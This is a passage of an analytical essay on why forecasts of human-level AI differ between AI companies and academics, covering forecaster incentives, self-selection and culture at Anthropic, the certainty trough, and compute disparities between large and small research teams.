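Halving the weight from 1 to 0.5 doubles the shading from four years to eight, so the person who expects human-level AI in 12 years now says 4. Forecasts of distant events probably have a low weight, since few people will remember them when the date comes. If so, incentives should distort predicted dates for human-level AI more than predictions of next year's benchmark scores.

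In the model, audiences take forecasts at face value, but experienced investors may not. If they know that founders usually shorten their forecasts by four years, they will add four years back, and an honest founder who says 12 years will seem to mean 16. Even founders who dislike exaggeration then have a reason to shorten their forecasts.

### Evidence from economic forecasting

Economists can study these incentives in professions where forecasts can soon be checked. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) asked why professional forecasters so often disagree with the consensus, which is public and usually more accurate than their own forecasts. They argued that employers value publicity as well as accuracy, and that the press praises whoever was most accurate in a given year.

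In their model, all forecasters agree on the probability p(x) of each outcome. The expected pay of someone who predicts x is

base pay − s(μ − x)² + bP × p(x)/n(x)

Here μ is the average expected outcome, and n(x) is the number of people who predict x. P is the value of the publicity for being right, which is shared among those who predicted correctly. The weights s and b measure how much the employer rewards accuracy and publicity. If the employer rewards only accuracy, everyone predicts μ.

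If forecasters care only about publicity, their predictions will vary widely even when they agree about what is likely. Suppose that 100 of them think economic growth has a 50% chance of being 2%, a 25% chance of being 1% and a 25% chance of being 3%, and that publicity is a prize shared equally by those who predict correctly. If they all predict 2%, each has a 50% chance of winning one hundredth of the prize, so each can expect 0.5% of it. The first to switch to 3% has a 25% chance of winning the whole prize. People keep switching until 50 of them predict 2% and 25 predict each of the other figures, when everyone can expect 1% of the prize.

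The model also implies that the forecasters whose employers care most about publicity will make the most unusual predictions. Laster and colleagues tested this in an earlier version of the paper, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report. They used 1,197 year-ahead forecasts of US economic growth, made by 129 firms between 1976 and 1995, and sorted the firms into six categories. They expected industrial corporations, which use forecasts for internal planning, to stay closest to the consensus, and independent forecasters, who sell their own expertise, to stray furthest from it.

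Both predictions held. Forecasts from industrial corporations differed from the consensus by an average of 0.37 percentage points, and those from independent forecasters by 0.82. The type of employer explained 10% of the variation in distance and less than 1% of the variation in direction. Forecasters at some kinds of firm therefore strayed further from the consensus than others, but they were not reliably more optimistic.

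The difference could also arise among forecasters who believe what they publish. Unconventional economists may be more likely to start their own firms, in which case the employer did not cause it. Overconfidence could also lead forecasters away from the consensus. Laster and colleagues describe a 1996 study by Ehrbeck and Waldmann, who preferred that explanation after their own models of strategic bias failed to fit forecasts of interest rates.

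A desire for publicity could explain why AI forecasts are scattered, but not why company leaders' forecasts tend to fall on the early side of the surveys. That requires an incentive that favours one side. Exchange-rate forecasts are a closer comparison, because a weak currency helps exporters and hurts importers. According to Laster and colleagues, a 1990 study by Takatoshi Ito found that these forecasts leaned towards whatever would benefit the forecaster's employer. Ito called this "wishful expectations" and could not tell whether the forecasters were doing it deliberately. Laster and colleagues did not find the same pattern in the growth forecasts they studied, but they note that their categories did not separate firms that gain a lot from a strong economy from firms that gain little.

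An AI company is more like Ito's exporters, because the company's value depends heavily on how soon its technology will work. This makes a biased forecast plausible, but it does not show by how many years the bias would shift the date.

Another of their ideas, the "Rolodex hypothesis", may apply even better to AI. Journalists who want a range of views may keep calling the same optimist and the same pessimist, whether or not either is right. This would reward extreme forecasts immediately, before human-level AI arrives. It would also affect which forecasts the public hears, even if every forecaster were honest.

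### Caution can also be a strategy

The same desire to look good can push forecasts towards the consensus. In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) compare a winner-take-all contest with a setting where an audience judges each forecaster's talent by checking the forecast against what happens. In the contest, forecasters exaggerate their differences from one another. In the second setting, if the audience expects honesty, they shade their forecasts towards what everyone believed at the start.

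Suppose, for example, that everyone starts out expecting human-level AI in 2045. A researcher then receives private evidence pointing to 2025 and gives it the same weight as the common view, so the researcher's honest forecast is 2035. An audience that trusts this forecast will work out that the evidence pointed to 2025. But the researcher expects the true date to be 2035, so evidence pointing to 2025 will probably look poor in retrospect. The researcher would therefore rather seem to have had evidence pointing to 2035. An honest person with that evidence would forecast 2040, halfway between 2035 and 2045, so the researcher says 2040.

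If the audience understands that the researcher is tempted to slant forecasts, the slant disappears, but the forecasts become vague. The researcher might then say only that human-level AI will come "somewhat sooner than most people think".

Start-ups seeking funding resemble the contest, because investors see little value in a tenth company with the same idea. University departments are probably closer to the second situation, since a professor's reputation depends on colleagues' judgement over many years. If so, some academic caution about timelines may be as strategic as some company optimism. Academics who move their forecasts towards the consensus would also make it look stronger than it is, which could discourage others from disagreeing.

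Real forecasters usually face several of these pressures at once. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines reputation, contests and a direct preference for high or low forecasts in a single model, and reviews the evidence for it from the large literature on financial analysts. An AI company's chief scientist might want to stand out from rivals, keep the respect of former university colleagues and raise the share price, but only the last motive clearly favours an early date.

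The forecasts in these studies can be checked against quarterly statistics or daily prices. AI forecasters have no comparable record for human-level AI, so the effect sizes found in economics can't be assumed to apply to them. The economic evidence mainly shows that paid experts sometimes give forecasts that differ from their best estimates, even when their audience will soon be able to check them.

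### "The AI Timelines Scam"

Jessica Taylor's 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam* applied this kind of suspicion to AI. Taylor was responding to an AI organisation that expected AGI within about 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, saying that publishing them might help someone build AGI sooner. A colleague of hers called this a very good lie, because nobody could disprove it. Taylor argued that social and political pressures were systematically making timelines too short, and gave three kinds of evidence.

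The neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted in 2009 that his project would simulate a human brain within ten years. The resulting Human Brain Project received €1.3 billion from the European Union. Taylor says many people already considered it a failure in 2013.

Taylor's next example was fear of a rival. In 1982 Japan's government began the Fifth Generation project, an attempt to build AI with massively parallel computers. American companies set up a joint research venture in response, and the US Defense Department started a large programme. The Japanese project fell far short of its goals. A 1992 New York Times article reported that some American computer scientists privately thought their colleagues had overstated the threat to win government support. Taylor saw a similar pattern in claims that DeepMind or China would soon build AGI unless more careful people did so first.

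Finally, she argued that the field punished its critics. Colleagues shunned Hubert Dreyfus after he attacked AI research in 1965, and in 2018 several researchers criticised Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of deep learning, for finding faults without offering an alternative. If critics must have a better plan for AGI before they may object to one, every acceptable contribution to the debate will suggest a way AGI could come soon.

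Taylor did not think most people were consciously lying. She thought it possible but unlikely that some researchers had private evidence for short timelines.

The blogger Scott Alexander objected to the word "scam" because he thought Taylor was accusing people of fraud while defending only the much weaker claim that they were biased. Taylor replied that Bernie Madoff ran a pyramid scheme whether or not he was fully conscious of lying. Her reply shows that a harmful system can run without conscious liars, but people who hear "scam" will usually assume an intent to deceive, which her evidence did not establish.

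Alexander's other objection is stronger. He agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic, but most of the people he knew who expected AGI soon worked for non-profits, and several of those Taylor criticised were professors. He thought someone could write an equally convincing essay about bias towards long timelines. One reader argued that long timelines were the dominant view among AI researchers, who associated short ones with hype and feared that their funding would collapse if the hype did. This reader cited public statements by Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Rodney Brooks that AGI was far away. Another reader pointed out that universities and think tanks sell advice, so they benefit when a technology seems both powerful and dangerous.

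The essay's section on critics has another weakness. Taylor quoted researchers' replies to Marcus, but Zachary Lipton and others seem to have been objecting to Marcus claiming credit for familiar criticisms rather than defending short timelines. Lipton wrote that Taylor's quotation of him lacked context and that he was considerably more sceptical of near-term AGI than Marcus. Taylor added a note to the essay.

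Six years later, another participant in the original discussion wrote that they had badly underestimated AI's practical importance, and that its boosters had been right about the direction of progress, whatever their incentives. This shows the danger of treating a forecaster's incentives as evidence that the forecast is wrong, though it does not refute Taylor's claim that the incentives existed. Someone who dismissed every optimistic forecast in 2019 because the forecaster stood to gain would have been less prepared for the following years than someone who took a few of them seriously.

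The discussion also included a useful proposal that forecasters with confidential arguments could publish their full range of probabilities, withhold those arguments, and state roughly how much of the forecast depends on them. If 30% of the case for an early date is secret, outsiders can examine the other 70%.

### Lying, selective emphasis and motivated belief

Incentives can affect a published forecast in at least three ways, and they call for different responses.

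A liar states a date they do not believe, like the person in the simple model who expects human-level AI in 12 years but says 8.

Forecasters can give audiences different impressions of the same forecast without saying anything false. For example, a founder might give human-level AI a 10% chance by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2070. The founder can tell investors that it could arrive by 2030 and tell a parliamentary committee that it might well take until the 2060s. Neither audience learns that the founder's median is 2040. Using a loose definition of AGI with one audience and a strict one with another has the same effect.

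Motivated belief changes a researcher's private view. A researcher who spends every day among people who expect AGI soon, and who will become rich if they are right, may notice evidence for that view more readily and examine objections more harshly. The researcher then honestly reports 8 years but would have believed 12 in another job. In the model, the reward has changed *m*, and the researcher reports *m* accurately.

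Comparing private and public statements is the most direct test for lying. If a company's leaders are exaggerating, internal emails, evidence from court cases and anonymous polls should show later dates than its public statements. The August 2026 poll of Anthropic's staff is some evidence against simple lying, since most respondents also expected rapid progress. An executive who made up early dates would have had to persuade most of the company as well. The poll cannot rule out motivated belief, because staff who had convinced themselves of an early date would give the same answers.

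Outsiders know both the public and private versions of a company's estimate in only one case, Anthropic's August risk report. The public version suggested slower progress than the private one, which looks like selective emphasis. The difference also fits the table of incentives, because a company near its own safety threshold has a reason to make progress sound slower, even if it has told investors for years that progress is fast.

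A survey can make selective emphasis harder by fixing one definition of human-level AI and requiring the dates by which respondents see a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of it arriving. Respondents then can't give only the most convenient date. Researchers could also compare the dates that the same person gave investors, journalists and legislators in the same month.

Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight. Sceptics of company forecasts compare them to tobacco executives' claims that smoking is safe, but people would have had good reason to listen if those executives had said it was deadly. Similarly, a chief executive who announces a delay is more credible than one who announces a breakthrough, and a professor whose date is far earlier than their colleagues' has probably not chosen it to fit in. With AI, it is hard to tell which statements are against the speaker's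 interest. For example, a warning that AGI is close and dangerous may invite regulation, but it also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful.

People's decisions about their own money and careers are harder to fake than a stated date. Those decisions can reveal that someone doesn't believe their own forecast, but they don't show that a sincere forecast is unbiased, because people also act on beliefs they hold partly because those beliefs benefit them.

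A survey experiment could measure how much people deliberately shade their forecasts. Researchers would randomly assign staff at several companies and universities to give a forecast either anonymously or under their own name for publication. If named company staff said 8 years on average and anonymous ones said 12, the four-year difference would estimate λ/2. Universities might show a difference in the opposite direction.

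That experiment would not detect motivated belief, because people would hold it in private as well. To detect it, researchers would have to compare people who have seen the same evidence but have different stakes in the answer. Suppose a company allows only staff with at least two years' service to sell their shares. Employees who joined just before and just after the cut-off have worked with the same models and heard the same internal news, but only the first group can sell, while the second still depends on the company's future value. If, a year later, those who had sold forecast clearly later dates for human-level AI than those who could not sell, money would be a likely reason.

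## People join organisations that share their expectations

Company staff could expect human-level AI sooner than academics do even if they had no extra information or reason to exaggerate. Someone who thinks it will arrive in ten years has a strong reason to apply to a company that is building it, while someone who thinks it is 60 years away may prefer to work on medical imaging. Because of this selection effect, forecasts will differ between the two workplaces even if nobody changes their forecast after taking the job.

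### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 researchers each have a best guess for the arrival of human-level AI. The numbers here are invented. The guesses follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 2060 and a standard deviation of 15 years. Everyone who expects human-level AI before 2050 joins an AI company, and everyone else stays at a university. The cut-off, in standard deviations from the mean, is

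z = (2050 − 2060) / 15 ≈ −0.67

About 25% of a normal distribution lies below that point, so about 250 people join. Their average guess is

2060 − 15 × φ(z) / Φ(z) = 2060 − 15 × 0.319 / 0.252 ≈ 2041

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off, and Φ(z) is the share of the curve below it. The company's average forecast is 19 years earlier than the whole group's. The average for the 750 who stay at university is about 2066, so a survey comparing the two workplaces would show a 25-year gap even though nobody has changed their mind.

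Real sorting is much weaker, because people also choose jobs for the salary, the city or the colleagues. Let ρ be the correlation between how early someone expects human-level AI and how keen they are to join. If the keenest people join, and both traits follow a normal distribution, the company's lead over the whole group is ρ times what perfect sorting would produce:

| Share of researchers who join | Lead with perfect sorting (ρ = 1) | Lead with weak sorting (ρ = 0.3) |
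|---|---|---|
| 25% | 19 years | 6 years |
| 5% | 31 years | 9 years |
| 1% | 40 years | 12 years |

Even a weak link between beliefs and job choice can produce a ten-year gap in forecasts when an employer hires only the few people who most want to work there. The gap shrinks as the organisation grows and has to recruit people who are less keen. This may be one reason that, before 2015, the small community of AGI researchers predicted the earliest dates for human-level AI.

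The example does not show which workplace is right. AI Impacts describes a case in which forecasters are unbiased but make random errors. Those who enter the field are then the ones whose errors were optimistic, and the whole group's average of 2060 is the best estimate. But if the 250 joined because they had noticed a real trend that the others ignored, including the others would make the estimate worse. In both cases, agreement among the company's staff is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who disagreed would not have joined.

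### Forecasts before and after a change of job

If selection explains the gap, people who join organisations that expect human-level AI early should already expect it early when they join. Few people have published forecasts both before and after changing organisations, but some well-known researchers have.

Shane Legg wrote on his blog in December 2009, the year before he co-founded DeepMind, that human-level AI would most likely arrive in about 2025 and that his average expectation was 2028. He had been predicting roughly 2025 for ten years. At the end of 2011, when DeepMind was still a small start-up, he left the forecast unchanged. Google bought the company in 2014, and in 2023 Legg, now chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. He made his forecast before DeepMind existed, so he cannot have picked it up there. It hardly changed over 14 years of inside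 information, as the company grew from a few people into one of the world's largest AI laboratories. He may have foreseen the trend unusually well, or he may be reluctant to revise a public forecast.

Neither selection nor company culture explains Geoffrey Hinton's early forecast well. He joined Google without one, and for most of his ten years there he expected general-purpose AI to be decades away. In March 2023 he told CBS News that he had until recently thought it would take 20 to 50 years, and now thought it might take 20 or less. He announced his departure on 1 May, and two days later he gave a range of 5 to 20 years on Twitter, adding that he had little confidence in it. What he saw at Google may have mattered more. He was impressed, for example, that PaLM, a Google language model, could explain why a joke was funny. His forecast also stayed early after he left.

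Most of the change in Daniel Kokotajlo's AGI forecast came before he joined OpenAI in 2022. By his own account, he moved from about 2050 to about 2030 during 2020. The New York Times reported in June 2024 that he had predicted 2050 in an earlier job at an AI safety organisation, and that after working at OpenAI he gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2027. Those two forecasts alone could suggest that his employer influenced him, but only about three years of the 23-year change came while he worked there.

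Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. His median forecast for AGI was 2028 when the group published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, and about 2030 by the end of that year. In November 2026 the group moved its timeline five months earlier, citing METR's assessment of Anthropic, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026). The forecasts moved in both directions after he left, which suggests that he was responding to evidence, though his new colleagues also expect AGI soon.

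Dario Amodei was interested in the subject long before he had a company to promote. In 2007 he told a friend that the Singularity, when AI surpasses the human brain, would come by 2040, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Mind-Merging With Machines By 2040 Was Reportedly Once The Plan*, which relays reporting by The New York Times. He joined the Chinese company Baidu's AI laboratory in 2014. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he says he still holds a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, the "Big Blob of Compute", that computing power and data matter more than clever techniques.

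By the time he worked at OpenAI, Amodei took the possibility of early AGI very seriously. Before the company began training GPT-3, his safety team worried that the model might reach AGI, which delayed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft by several months, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of a report by The Information. Selection can explain why Amodei, who expected the Singularity within his lifetime, went to work on AI, but not why his forecast then moved from 2040 to about 2028.

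These four cases are weak evidence because all four people became well known partly for their views on AI's future, and the public remembers an early forecast much better if later events make it look reasonable. A researcher who joined a start-up in 2011 expecting AGI by 2018, and then left for a job at a bank, would not have become a well-known example.

### How Anthropic chooses its staff

Journalists have described recruitment and internal culture at Anthropic in more detail than at any other company. Its seven co-founders all left OpenAI because they wanted to build a company that put safety first, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. Over the years, more than half of them lived in the San Francisco house that Amodei shared with his sister, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s “Weird” Billionaire Boss Once Had A Plan To Pacify The Masses*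 (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. People who choose to work and live together like this probably agreed about a lot beforehand. The founders split from OpenAI over safety, not over when AGI would arrive, so the leaders of both companies still expected it soon.

Later recruits to Anthropic had to pass a "culture interview", even for back-office jobs. One hiring manager described it to a rejected candidate as "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview", according to Washington Post extracts in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026). Znews' *Bên trong văn hóa của doanh nghiệp AI nghìn tỷ USD* reports that an applicant was told to prepare for the interview by reading Amodei's essays on the good and bad futures AI could bring. The company also asks candidates about money versus mission, and its careers page uses the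 word "mission" six times to describe the interviews, according to Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026).

A test of commitment to the mission can indirectly favour people who expect human-level AI soon, even though none of these reports mentions a question about dates. Anyone who expects it in 2090 will find it hard to sound urgent about making it safe. People's own choices about where to work can have the same effect. Amodei has written that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited chose it because of some responsible practice it was known for, as Sukheja reports in *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies*. Those practices matter more to someone who thinks dangerous AI is close.

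Some people change their minds before they join a company. In May 2020 Deep Ganguli, then research director at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, read OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. The results, and the lack of any sign that progress was slowing, convinced him that he could not stay on the sidelines, according to *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*. He later joined Anthropic, where his friend Jack Clark already worked. The paper was public, so academics who stayed where they were could read the same evidence. His move is therefore a fairly clear example of someone changing their beliefs before changing employer, although he did not give a date for human-level AI.

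Selection may be getting weaker. Anthropic grew from about 1,000 employees in November 2024 to about 5,300 at the time of its stock market filing, so at least four in five had been there for two years or less. *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei worried that new hires were not coming for the mission. The Week's *Anthropic: The ‘responsible’ AI company?* reports that nearly all employees were millionaires after the November share sale. The chance of becoming rich gives people with no particular view of AGI a good reason to apply. In the worked example with weak sorting, the company's lead falls from 12 years to 9 when it grows from employing 1% of the available researchers to 5%.

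Even so, almost no one who answered the August 2026 staff poll said AI would never manage any of the poll's eight tasks. If so many of them were recent recruits, either Anthropic was still choosing people who expected rapid progress or the newcomers soon came to expect it too.

### What happens after people join

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, often talks to staff about the future of AI. He holds all-staff talks twice a month, which employees jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". A large fraction of the company attends, and he answers questions on Slack between talks, according to Fortune. Staff also receive bound copies of his 14,000-word essay on the promise of AI, according to Freedom Bunker. The Washington Post, as excerpted on Slashdot, reports that people at the company treat a set of beliefs as obvious, including that AI will inevitably supersede humans.

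Jasmine Sun gives a similar account in *I Spent a Year Talking to Anthropic Employees* (The New York Times, 2026). According to The Week's summary, staff think less about their new wealth than about what people will do if AI takes all the jobs and about the approach of recursive self-improvement, when AI systems could build better versions of themselves without people. According to an Axios report in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), people inside Anthropic also expect superintelligent AI soon.

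These accounts rely mostly on interviews, many of them anonymous, and describe a general mood rather than the range of dates people expect. They can also be misleading. In the same Axios report, Amodei rejects an earlier story that many people at Anthropic think humanity should hand some of its decisions to AI. He says the claim came from confusing the automation of particular tasks with letting AI govern. But the August poll supports the broader impression that staff expect very rapid progress.

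Daily conversation can move a forecast without anyone learning anything new. In another invented example, a recruit arrives expecting human-level AI in 2060, and the colleagues' average is 2041. Each month the recruit moves 10% of the remaining distance towards that average. After a year the gap is

19 × 0.9¹² ≈ 5 years

The recruit now expects human-level AI in 2046. If three colleagues mention the same impressive benchmark result, the recruit may also count it as three pieces of evidence.

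Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan gives a different account of why newcomers change their minds. In The New York Times' *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*, he says that many people arrive thinking AI is important but doubting the long-term concerns. They then find the systems more capable, and the trend much steeper, than they had expected. If he is right, the culture interview did not screen out every sceptic, and those who got through changed their views because of what they saw the models do. But newcomers start using the models in the same weeks they start listening to Amodei, so they may not know which of the two convinced them. Kaplan also has an obvious reason to credit the evidence.

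Anthropic could learn more by sorting the answers to its August poll by joining date and department. If people in their first month gave the same answers as people who joined in 2022, selection would be the more likely cause. If expectations rose with time at the company, the workplace would be changing them. Staff in departments such as finance attend the same talks as researchers but do not watch training runs. If expectations rose as steeply in finance as in research, conversation would be a more likely explanation than inside information.

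### Who leaves

A company can also become more uniform because dissenters leave. At Anthropic this effect is probably tiny. Its filing gives "regrettable attrition", usually meaning departures that an employer would have liked to prevent, as 1% over the 12 months to September 2026. Suppose everyone in that 1% had expected human-level AI 20 years later than their colleagues did. Their departure would have moved the company's average by

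0.01 × 20 years = 0.2 years

That is about ten weeks. The true effect could be larger, because the figure excludes people whom Anthropic was content to lose, some of whom may have disagreed with its direction. Employees also have a good reason to put off resigning until after a share sale, so the rate could rise once they have sold.

The best-known recent departures would, if anything, have made the average forecast within AI companies later. Jacob Coxon left over what he saw as the industry's rush towards superintelligence, as Chivers (2026) reports in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*. Joe Benton, who describes himself as a former manager of one of Anthropic's safety teams, raised similar concerns days later, according to The New Indian Express' *Second Anthropic insider raises alarm over AI race to superintelligence* (2026). People who resign because superintelligence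 may be close presumably expect AGI soon themselves, so companies can lose critics without losing anyone who doubts that AGI is near.

### The certainty trough

*Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's history of nuclear missile guidance, gives a more detailed account of how belief in a technology varies with distance from it. It compares how much different groups doubted the official figures for missile accuracy. Engineers who produced the figures had some doubts, because they knew how many assumptions went into them. Managers and military users, who relied on the figures without producing them, had the fewest. Critics outside the missile programmes, including people committed to a rival technology such as the manned bomber, had the most. This pattern is called the "certainty trough" because doubt dips between the people closest to the work and those furthest from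 it.

If this pattern holds for the claim that current methods will soon produce human-level AI, executives, sales staff and investors would be the most confident, researchers who train the models would be more hesitant, and outsiders would be the most doubtful. The theory is about how firmly people believe a claim, not how early a date they give. According to UNIAN, Tao Lin, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has said that superhuman AI could appear within 15 months. That is a very early date, but "could" allows for a lot of doubt.

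The outer part of MacKenzie's certainty trough fits fairly well, since the American public and academics are both more doubtful than company researchers. Yann LeCun remained sceptical of language models while at Meta, but he also fits the pattern because he was committed to a different method.

Evidence about the researchers is mixed. Hinton had little confidence in his own range, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic struggled to interpret the confidential evidence on acceleration. The New Yorker's *What Is Claude? Anthropic Doesn't Know, Either* describes a taxonomy by the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick, in which "fanboys" think language models are intelligent and will soon be superintelligent, while "curmudgeons" see only a trick. The enthusiasts it quotes include Marc Andreessen, an investor who doesn't build models, and MacKenzie would expect someone in that position to be confident.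 But the title refers to uncertainty about what Claude is, and a researcher can be unsure of that while being quite sure that its successors will arrive soon.

In the interviews that Field and colleagues conducted, company researchers do not seem especially hesitant about timing. The trough may better describe views on whether companies can keep advanced AI under control. According to Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns*, more than two dozen people told Axios about tension at the two companies between workers worried about the risks and managers trying to protect their company's competitive position. In that dispute, the people closest to the models have more doubts about safety than their managers do.

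MacKenzie's pattern does not hold for every technology. In *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), Myanna Lahsen found that some climate modellers were so attached to their models that they overlooked weaknesses other atmospheric scientists noticed. Researchers who spend years training language models could be equally attached to them. The comparison with missiles is also loose, because guidance engineers could consult test flights, but nobody has test data on when human-level AI will arrive. A proper test would be to ask researchers, managers and outsiders for the years by which they see a 10% and a 90% chance of human-level AI. If MacKenzie's pattern holds, managers should give the narrowest range, even if their median matches the researchers'.

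## The case that large and small teams bet on different methods

An organisation's budget limits the research methods it can try. A company that can buy tens of thousands of specialised chips has good reason to pursue methods that improve with more computing power, and it can forecast by extending the improvement it has already measured. A university group or a small start-up could not compete on computing power, so it has reason to look for an idea that the large companies have missed, and nobody can predict when such an idea will come by extending a trend.

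The two approaches produce forecasts of different shapes, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a company's models need another 45 points on some index to reach human level and have been gaining 15 points a year. The company expects to wait three years. If the real rate turns out to be anything from 10 to 20 points a year, the wait will be between about two and four and a half years. A professor believes instead that one breakthrough is missing, and that someone has a 5% chance of making it in any given year. The chance that it arrives within *t* years is

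P(t) = 1 − 0.95^t

The professor's forecast reaches 10% after two years, 50% after about 13 years and 90% only after 45 years. Its median is ten years later than the company's, and its range is far wider.

But doubt about scaling alone does not explain the professor's late date. If the professor gave the breakthrough a 20% chance each year, the median wait would be about three years, the same as the company's.

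### Computing power at companies and universities

Industry has far more resources than academia. Allen and Taufer (2026) report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and that Epoch AI identified none that originated in academia. The computing power used to train notable models has been doubling roughly every five months, or growing about fivefold a year, so a university that doubled its computing power every year would still fall further behind.

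Universities also differ in how much they spend on research. In the latest year of a survey of American computing departments that award doctorates, research spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles hardly changed. AMI Labs, the start-up that Yann LeCun founded after leaving Meta, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to FutureSearch. That would pay for more than 22 years of research at a department spending $45.5 million a year.

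In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) asked 50 academics at 35 institutions about the computing power available to them. The typical respondent could use four GPUs, the chips that train most AI models, for days at a time. About 85% had no budget for renting computing power, and 17% trained language or image models from scratch, all with fewer than a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). These percentages are rough because Khandelwal and colleagues recruited a small sample through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth.

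They also measured how long it would take to reproduce Pythia, a family of openly published language models, on Nvidia's A100 chips with the most efficient settings:

| Parameters | Four A100s | Eight A100s |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 3 days | 2 days |
| 410 million | 12 days | 6 days |
| 1 billion | 18 days | 9 days |
| 2.8 billion | 71 days | 35 days |
| 6.9 billion | 170 days | 77 days |

A doctoral student with four A100s could train the three smallest models in about 33 days and measure how performance changes over a sixfold range of model size. To draw conclusions about a frontier model, the student would have to extrapolate far beyond that range.

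Small companies may be in much the same position as universities. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) found that researchers at large companies had more GPUs than those at small companies or universities, and that 15 of the 229 respondents had 86% of the GPUs reported. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found no strong correlation between computing power and whether a study came from academia or industry. But it examined published research, and the frontier companies now publish less of theirs.

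Public programmes narrow the gap only slightly. The US National Science Foundation's pilot of a national AI research resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. In September 2026 the foundation awarded $35 million for a permanent operations centre, less than the $45.5 million that one department spends on research in a year.

### Learning from other people's models

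*Why AI experts' jobs are always decades from being automated* (Hoskins, 2023) argues that academics cannot forecast AI well because they cannot run large-scale experiments and so do not learn from them. They work with small models or old public ones, while companies test stronger systems months before release. Universities also reward novelty, whereas recent progress came mostly from engineering bigger versions of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Many senior academics formed their expectations when neural networks barely worked. Hoskins concluded that most experts would not change their timelines because of progress from scaling.

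Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys, who work mainly at universities, moved their date for high-level machine intelligence 18 years earlier between 2022 and 2024. They were able to use ChatGPT even though they could not have trained it themselves.

A weaker version of Hoskins's claim still holds. Academics may learn the same things as company researchers, but later. *After the Award* (2026) lists programmes through which OpenAI, Anthropic and others give academics access to AI models or computing power. A professor with this access can test a finished model thoroughly, but still cannot train the same model at five sizes to find out which abilities appear as it grows, or see the results of a training run that is still in progress.

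### Do small teams have the new ideas?

If human-level AI needs a missing idea, it matters who is likely to find it. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, studied 42 million scientific articles, 5 million patents and 16 million software projects. They measured whether later work treated each one as a new starting point or as an extension of what came before. For a scientific paper, the score is

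D = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)

Here nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, nⱼ is the number that cite both, and nₖ is the number that cite only the references. Suppose that of 20 later papers, 6 cite only the paper, 2 cite both and 12 cite only its references. The score is then (6 − 2) / 20 = 0.2. A score of 1 means that every later paper cites the paper but none of its references, and −1 means that every later paper cites both.

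Disruption scores fell steadily as teams grew. Of papers with a single author, 8.6% were among the 5% most disruptive, compared with 1.4% of papers with ten authors. The pattern remained when Wu and colleagues compared the same scientists in teams of different sizes, so it can't be explained only by more original people preferring to work alone.

Later researchers have questioned the measure because larger teams cite more references, and a longer list lowers the score automatically. Suppose the paper in the example had ten more references, and two of the six later papers that had cited it but none of its references also cited one of the new ones. Four papers would then cite it alone and four would cite both it and its references, so the score would fall from 0.2 to zero, although the paper's ideas would be the same.

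After controlling for the length of reference lists and the number of citations, Petersen and colleagues found that disruption rose with team size. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that Petersen's group had counted citations for only five years, which they considered too short because small teams' work takes longer to attract attention. When citations were counted for ten years or more, small teams' work was again more disruptive.

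The newest evidence goes against small teams. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those in single-author papers. Larger teams then scored higher on disruption whether citations were counted for 2 years or for 30, which weakens the reply about short periods. Larger teams also do better on a new score that Huang and Xie designed, which compares a paper with one reference at a time. This score ranks a prize-winning or similarly celebrated paper above an ordinary one at least 94% of the time. However, celebrated papers also tend to attract many citations, so a score that mostly tracked citations could pass the same test.

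Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tried many reasonable combinations of data and assumptions. They found a consistent advantage for small teams, but it was so small that they doubted it mattered in practice. An effect that may be tiny, or may favor large teams instead, is a weak basis for a forecast about AI.

Even the original result bears only indirectly on timelines. Computer science and engineering were the consistent exceptions, perhaps because the database left out conference proceedings, where AI researchers publish much of their work. Wu and colleagues also measured team size by the number of authors, so a paper by three people at Google counts as the work of a small team. If small teams were better at finding new ideas, that would be a reason to expect human-level AI sooner, because large companies could quickly scale up any idea that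 a small team published.

### LeCun and world models

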